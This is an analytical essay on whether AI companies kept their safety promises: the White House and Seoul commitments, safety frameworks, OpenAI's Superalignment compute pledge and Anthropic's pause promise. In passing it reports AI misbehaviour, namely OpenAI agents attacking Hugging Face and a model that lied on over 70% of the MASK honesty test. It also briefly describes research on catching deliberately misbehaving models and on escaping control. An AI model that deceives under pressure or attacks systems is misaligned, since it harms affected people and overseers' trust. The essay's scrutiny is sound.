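Some of the sharpest criticism came from people inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward self-improving superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, and employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These sources are anonymous and describe opinions and debates more than decisions, but their accounts show that some people who knew the unreleased models supported a full stop.

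In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a different objection. He thought Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was the wrong person to set the pace because the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader does benefit if every company slows by the same amount, because its lead lasts longer.

The charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic is only partly convincing. Amodei never promised to stop, and within three months his company had delayed a major training run. But it also released new models frequently until three weeks before the second essay. OpenAI did pause some work, but it did so after accidents, and much of its research continued. The charge is stronger against Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders praised the direction and are not known to have changed anything.

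#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established firms from competitors. In September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," he wrote, according to Berkowitz. He repeated the accusation after the November essay, arguing that big laboratories could afford the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models could not.

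Anthropic's delay counts in its favor by the test Sacks set in September. His argument about costs is also a weak objection to the proposal, because Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier. The argument is stronger for a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had much revenue. The burden on such companies would depend heavily on how Congress defined the frontier.

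Other parts of the proposal would hurt the companies that supposedly want it. The government could block their training runs, and they would still be liable for harm even if they had complied, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An essay is weak evidence of what a company wants from a law, though. The bills its lobbyists support and the amendments they ask for would be better evidence.

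#### Whether restraint by one company achieves anything

Amodei's main argument against going much further alone, made in his September essay, is that Chinese projects will overtake American companies if they slow down by more than their lead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic made a similar argument about its rivals in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's safety framework likewise allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI.

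The argument is plausible for dangers that depend on the whole industry. If only one company waits six weeks, another may release the world's most capable model at about the time it would have arrived anyway. Similarly, when Claude was removed from the Pentagon's systems, other suppliers took over the work.

This argument is much weaker for accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and when OpenAI stops a training run, it removes the danger from that run regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic's spokesperson made the related point to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

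Amodei's own strategy also seems to conflict with the claim that one company's restraint achieves little. He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. If rivals copy its use of evaluators and testing, they might copy its delays too. Mowshowitz objects that a company trying to lead also pushes its rivals to build faster, and he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate.

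Anthropic's delay is a small test of these views. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh, though other news may have affected the price. By December 5, no rivals were known to have matched the delay, but they had had less than a week to respond.

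## Company promises made at the White House and in Seoul

The appeals of 2023 and 2026 mostly asked governments to make AI companies slow down, while governments asked the companies for promises. In July 2023, four months after the pause letter, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would define intolerable levels of risk and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels.

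Only the Seoul promise is clearly a restraint pledge. The White House commitments mostly require extra work, such as testing and reporting, which may delay a release but doesn't forbid it. Researchers have checked the White House commitments company by company, though, and the results show how much an outsider can learn from published documents alone.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws on the same issues took effect. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September text applied to any model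 more powerful than the company's own best. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to find out what the companies did. It divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording, and scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The averages below come from the longer version of the paper, whose scores differ slightly from the published ones.

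| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models do dangerous things | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | Work toward telling governments and other companies about risks | 4 | 50% |
| Model-weight security | Protect unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff | 3 | 17% |
| Outside reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
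| Marking AI content | Help people recognize AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Support safety teams and research, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 | 35% |

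OpenAI scored highest in the published version, with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, IBM 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere about 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 36.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.3%. The average is 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results and 52% in the longer version.

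The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The members may have done more to meet the commitments, but most are also large companies with plenty of staff to write reports.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The results section of the published paper gives the average as 22.9%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which receives full marks by default in a table in the longer version because it is not known to develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero brings the average back to 17%.

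### One indicator worked through

The commitment on model weights includes "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for noticing employees who might steal or leak the weights. To score this indicator, Wang and colleagues collected each company's main documents, such as safety policies, technical reports and blog posts. They then ran an automated search for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the pages it returned. Two of the four researchers scored the company separately, each supporting their score with a source and a quotation. If they disagreed, all four discussed the case until they settled on a score.

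Anthropic got the point because its safety framework mentioned an insider-risk program among its standard security measures. Amazon did not, because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models. OpenAI did not either, although it had the highest overall score. The researchers found nothing relevant for Adobe, Apple and several others.

Amazon and OpenAI may have had such a program despite their zeros. They had promised to protect the weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Anthropic's point is weak evidence too, since it shows only that the company had written that a program existed, and nobody tested whether the program would catch anyone.

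Anthropic's score on the neighboring indicator, which covers limiting access to the weights to staff who need it, depended heavily on wording. It got zero because its policy discussed tools for managing access without specifically mentioning the weights. Yet the same researchers credited Anthropic with introducing two-person controls to protect them. A company that did that is unlikely to let any employee copy the files, so the zero probably reflects an omission in the policy document.

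### What the scores miss

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did not disclose what it did. They argue that companies that made such prominent promises should show how they kept them, and that most could disclose more without harming their security. That demand is fair, but it means the score measures openness as much as conduct.

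Some high scores also mean little. Anthropic had no models that produced sound or images at the time, so it received all four points for marking such content by default. The eight companies that did have such models still averaged 83.9%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because commitments such as "advancing privacy" were so vague.

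In the longer version's table, OpenAI has full marks for red-teaming and for outside reporting. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, reported that OpenAI's rewards for outsiders who found problems did not cover problems with its models. It also cited a *Washington Post* account, based on an OpenAI insider, that the company had squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI may have improved its reward program before the end of 2024. The rushed testing is harder to reconcile with full marks, but it would not have lowered OpenAI's score, because the indicators cover whether a company tested its models and for which risks, not whether it took enough time.

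Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often in a weak form. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders who found flaws, but not those who found ways to make a model ignore its safeguards. He thought this arguably still complied because the commitment was so loosely worded.

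The scores also don't show whether signing changed anything. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The first seven signers averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, only some of the 16 companies explicitly said they would keep their pledges to the outgoing administration, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

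### The companies' written answers

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies to explain in writing how they had kept their promises under the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord. Twenty-seven technology companies had signed the accord in Munich that February to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates only the Munich promises, but it tests the same approach of judging companies by their own reports.

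The signers had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% gave the senator some information. Fewer than half used either of the other chances, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. The companies that reported covered about two-thirds of the eight Munich commitments on average. One commitment was to be transparent with the public, so a company that reported nothing failed to meet at least that one.

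The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without checking them. Its appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows how much the ratings depended on what a company chose to write. Google's website update mentioned media literacy only in general terms and received "partially met" for public education. Its letter to the senator listed election information panels and €25 million for educational programs, and received "met" for the same commitment. Almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings were given because a company had not submitted any report.

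The replies on the White House commitments are no easier to verify. Amazon (2025) wrote about security at some length, but mostly about how it encrypts customers' data. It had promised the White House that it would protect its own model weights from theft, but did not say how it does so. Google's reply, published with Amazon's, addressed the commitments one by one. On model weights, Google said it stores its models within its own infrastructure, where it "can apply" its security framework, then described an industry coalition it had helped found. Neither reply mentioned a program for detecting insider threats.

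Google's reply included one restriction that anyone could test, a limit on the election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. Most of the other claims in the letters concerned internal work or membership of industry groups.

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise was much more specific about when a company must stop. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signers would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. The signers committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

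The Seoul pledge had a deadline and a trigger, which the White House commitments lacked. But each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decide whether a model had crossed them. The text did not require an outside inspector or penalties. It let companies change their approach if they publicly explained why, but made no exception for a company whose competitors were less careful.

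#### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed at first, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. The table, drawn from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows the position in December 2025.

| Record | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
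| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing that counts | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarized its existing management of AI without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document concerned AI that runs on its devices.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge did not cause them to publish. The other seven original signers in the first row published theirs afterward, several of them in the days before the Paris summit. That timing suggests that the public deadline made staff finish work they would otherwise have postponed. The effect did not last. In March 2025, METR already listed the same twelve companies, with xAI's framework marked as a draft. Over the next nine months, xAI finished its framework, but none of the remaining signers published one.

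The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, judged the signers more strictly. Its February 2025 review found that most had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta was among them even though it had published a framework. A company could publish the required document but omit the thresholds or procedures it was supposed to contain.

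#### What the frameworks contain

By July 2026 the leading companies had written fuller frameworks, but reviewers still found them weak. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute organized the 2023 pause letter and is not neutral, but it left the grading to this outside panel. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for Mistral, with C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI in between. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no framework, and its D- mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

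The reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisers, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. The reviewers found nothing at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. These gaps affect the core of the Seoul promise, because a company cannot reliably hold back a dangerous model if nobody has both the duty and the power to do so.

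The institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text allowed companies to revise their approach, but a company that released a model above its own threshold because a rival had done so would still be breaking the promise it made in Seoul.

No company is known to have abandoned a model because of the promise it signed in Seoul. The closest case may be Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic might have imposed that restriction even if it had not signed.

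### Two tests of practice

#### Google's late documentation

On March 25, 2025, six weeks after the Seoul deadline, Google made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and called the release experimental. It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. Critics found little in the card about tests for severe risks.

Google had promised the White House that its public reports would include the safety evaluations it had conducted, and in Seoul it again promised to report on its models. Neither text set a deadline, so Google could argue that it was late but not in breach. It also said that full documentation would follow once the model was no longer experimental. This treated experimental models as outside the promise, which was not very convincing, because members of the public could already use the model and the label did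 not reduce their exposure or their need for the information.

The same problem came up a year later. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article, that Google first said its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the release. When asked again, Google said it had done additional evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on that new model. Google may well have tested the model before the release, but for a week outsiders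 had only the company's statements to rely on.

#### xAI's missed deadline

In February 2025 xAI met the Seoul deadline only with a draft that was largely placeholders. It published a more complete framework in August, six months late. Unlike most frameworks, that version set a numerical limit that outsiders could check. Under that limit, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models make false statements under pressure.

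One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that a model that acts on a user's computer may pose a greater risk of escaping control than a chatbot. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just inside the limit.

Anyone could compare the model's 71.9% with xAI's limit of 50%, but the limit did not stop xAI from releasing the model, because xAI also decided which models the limit covered. Amazon had similarly narrowed its halt on police use of facial recognition by rewording what the halt applied to. This evidence suggests that the Seoul pledge got companies to write frameworks, but it gives much less reason to think that the pledge changed which models they released.

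### From promise to law

Three governments have since passed laws on publishing such frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law applies to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 calculations, and it places stricter duties on those that also have high revenue (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect in January 2027.

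The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply, and its signatories must maintain a safety framework. Companies may decline to sign and show compliance in another way, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the law still applies to it.

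These laws adopted much of what the companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state proposals in the United States made little progress, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Legislators therefore did not have to write technical rules for a technology that changes every few months. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher cites, considers that flexibility a strength. But under California's law, each company sets the thresholds it must then obey.

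A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a "trust-but-verify" approach, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its more detailed voluntary policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. A company that could be fined for missing an ambitious target has an innocent reason to keep that target in a separate voluntary document, but the law then enforces the weaker promise.

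OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed how hard even a detailed framework would be to enforce. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity skills as "High", which under its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. The company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard, but it called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. OpenAI also admitted that it had no robust way to measure that kind of independence, so it could not properly test the condition it was relying on. No independent body could settle the question before the release. The maximum fine for a violation under SB 53 is $1 million, which is small for a company then valued at $730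 billion.

Most evidence of compliance by the end of 2026 comes from the companies' own documents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Those deadlines had a larger effect on what companies published than the Seoul deadline had on companies such as Mistral. But the reviewers relied on public materials and the companies' survey answers, much as Wang and colleagues had relied on disclosures. The reviewers could not inspect test results or security systems, or observe the meetings at which executives approved a release.

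Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, obtain access to their models and order a recall. In its first four months with these powers, it does not seem to have published any finding on whether a company followed its own framework, and California does not seem to have published one either. The American duty may end before any such finding is published, because in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal framework requirement.

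## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research

In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI separately promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to one safety problem over four years. Compute is the capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. The White House commitments, on which OpenAI later scored highest, did not set a budget for safety.

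OpenAI wanted to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people would do what people intend, a problem it called superintelligence alignment. The usual training method relies on people to judge a model's answers, so OpenAI expected it to fail once the answers were too advanced for people to judge. A new Superalignment team aimed to solve the problem within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team.

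The team needed many chips to carry out most of its plan. It intended to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to expand that research. The team would use other AI systems to help evaluate work that people could not check, and would search automatically for signs of bad behavior. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them.

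The promise was a restraint pledge only indirectly. It did not stop or limit any project, but chips reserved for safety research would not be available for products or for training stronger models. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one, so the new team was partly existing staff under a new name.

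### What 20% could mean

Kahn (2024), in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the 20%. Nobody told the team whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and kept all of them running for four years. One unit running for one year supplies one unit-year, so the original fleet would supply 400 unit-years. The figures in this example are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

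| Reading of the promise | Units in each of the four years | Total unit-years | Share of the original 100 units | Share once the fleet has tripled to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the fleet every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 20% | 6.7% |
| A fifth of the fleet, spread over four years | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5% | 1.7% |
| The same total, mostly at the end | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 2%, then 14% | 0.7%, then 4.7% |

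The first reading gives the researchers four times as much computing power as either of the others. It is also the most natural reading, because 80 unit-years is a fifth of what the original fleet can supply in four years.

The last column shows the effect of the words "secured to date", which tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Chips it acquired later did not count. If its fleet grew from 100 units to 300, the promised 20 units would fall from a fifth of the fleet to a fifteenth. A reader who took the announcement to mean a fifth of whatever OpenAI owned would then expect 60 units, three times the amount promised.

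### What the team received

Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's regular budget, which managers revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

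In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips had delayed the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting computing power. Five said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then reinstated him within days. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, lost his board seat and never returned to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments over chips. If they are right, the promise depended on Sutskever's standing in the company. Another source said the team had lacked computing power from the beginning, in which case OpenAI may never have started to carry out the promise.

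This is fairly good evidence that the team received much less than a fifth. The sources agreed on the main point and named the executives involved. They took a risk by talking, since OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing it. But the sources were anonymous, and people who lose a budget fight have reason to describe it unfavorably. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's questions. Leike supported the account under his own name when he resigned, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", though he gave no figures.

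In April 2026, a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that the team had received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The reporters drew on memos that Sutskever and other OpenAI staff had compiled about Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

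That figure is hard to reconcile with the first reading in the table. In the invented example, 20 units would be 2% of the fleet only if it had grown from 100 units to 1,000 in the team's ten months. The figure does fit the other two readings. Five units are 1.7% of a fleet that has tripled to 300, and a company that planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year might give the team 2% in the first. OpenAI could therefore have given the team very little computing power without clearly breaking the wording of its promise.

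### Resignations and later safety staff

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then broke up the Superalignment team, less than a year into the four-year pledge, and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

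Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing over theories about how to control much stronger ones. This research strategy was defensible, but the 2023 promise had been about controlling the much stronger models.

The Information reported that several AI safety experts outside OpenAI also thought it might have been a mistake to separate the team from the rest of the company's research. If so, spreading its members across the company could have made their work more useful. But The Information added that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, and its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board.

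The departures continued through the summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) named eight researchers who had left in addition to Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, thought people were "individually giving up" and estimated that the number working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. OpenAI uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

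The named departures make a large loss credible, but the totals are one critic's estimate, made four months after he left. The totals also depend on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some former members of the Superalignment team were doing similar work elsewhere in OpenAI. The company responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. Prominent researchers outside OpenAI, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought AGI was decades away and the concern about it exaggerated, and anyone who agreed with them would see little harm in the departures.

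Later in 2024 OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had studied the risks of AGI and ways to reduce them. But Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who had joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Their work included building the models' guardrails, preparing for severe risks, writing policies for the models' behavior and investigating misuse.

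Kolter's figure of 200 and Kokotajlo's figure of 16 are compatible because Kolter counted everyone who worked on safety, while Kokotajlo counted only those who worked on future AGI. OpenAI could expand the larger group while the smaller one shrank. Neither count measures how much computing power the groups received or how freely their members could object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni raised concerns about that freedom after OpenAI fired them later in 2026.

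### Testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Kolter testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, filed in 2024. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the organization's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The trial took place in federal court in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but each side chose people who would help its case.

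Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team. She testified that OpenAI became less interested in research and more interested in products while she was there. When the company told her it would dissolve her team, it let the members look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she left because she found none that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would find it hard to fulfill its mission without such work, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

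According to the same report, Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband the Superalignment team. Fortune had reported that team's end in May of that year, so she or the court reporter probably confused the two closures. The error does not affect her account of her own team.

Campbell also testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The newsletter's one-sentence summary of the testimony doesn't include who allowed the deployment or whether it harmed anyone. The incident probably came before the 20% promise, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it is evidence of how well an internal safety board could delay a product rather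 than of how OpenAI used its computing power.

In a recorded deposition, Murati said that Altman had incorrectly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman testified that he considered himself honest and had not tried to deceive the company's directors, some of whom had accused him of misleading them.

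#### The cross-examination

OpenAI said it needed commercial income to develop safe and powerful AI. On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI required huge amounts of computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission."

That answer is hard to reconcile with the Superalignment plan, which depended on a great deal of computing power. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it needed Microsoft's money and chips to do this kind of safety research at all, but that would explain only why it wanted more computing power, not how it divided what it had between products and safety.

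Campbell made other concessions that helped OpenAI. She said Musk's company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She had also supported Altman's return in November 2023 because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart. These answers make her more credible, since she did not simply repeat Musk's case. Kolter, whom OpenAI called, said it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety". But he joined the board three months after the Superalignment team ended, so he could not say from experience how its requests for chips were handled.

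#### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI won completely in that court, but the ruling did not settle whether the company had neglected safety. The jury did not need to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because Musk had missed the deadline. Even a ruling on that question would not have covered the 20% promise, because Musk's claims were about breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Before testimony began, the judge warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

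The Musk trial produced private messages, emails and Brockman's journal, but no known record of the Superalignment team's computing budget. By contrast, laboratory notebooks and letters disclosed in the patent suit over the 1977 insulin experiments contradicted the university's public account.

### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

OpenAI denies breaking the promise. In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, the company wrote that it was still upholding the commitment and that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team. If other teams' work counts, the chips that the Superalignment team received are weak evidence of how much computing power went to safety overall.

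The 2023 announcement gives this reply some support. In it, OpenAI assigned the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute". So Kahn's headline finding, that the team never got the 20%, doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

But the letter also widened the promise's scope. In the announcement, OpenAI had described the Superalignment team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse and bias. In the letter, it called the promise a commitment to "AI safety", a term that can include the existing work too. Work that OpenAI would have needed anyway to sell its products could then count toward the 20%. Amazon similarly kept its halt on police use of facial recognition but redefined what the halt covered.

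On OpenAI's reading, if the team described as the chief bet received only a percent or two, other teams must have used most of the promised computing power, or OpenAI must have planned to deliver it later. The company does not seem to have published figures for either.

The promise probably had little effect on how OpenAI divided its chips. The Superalignment team had to compete with other teams in the same quarterly budget, and managers would have had less reason to refuse its requests if they had felt bound to give it a fixed share. The promise may have affected staffing more, since OpenAI brought in researchers from other teams and advertised for more, but the team lasted only ten months.

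The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still supply a large amount of computing power in the final months and say it had kept its promise. Outsiders could check that claim only if OpenAI published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which projects it counted.

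## Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework any AI company published. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. Most of the evidence about how Anthropic applied the RSP comes from its own publications and from Holden Karnofsky, an employee who led the policy's 2026 rewrite. Outside evaluators have checked only parts of the record.

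### An if-then rule

The RSP listed abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each one required. For example, if tests showed that a new model could help people with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect the model against theft and misuse to a standard it had written beforehand. If it could not meet the standard in time, it would have to hold back the model and stop developing stronger ones. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, called this an implicit requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

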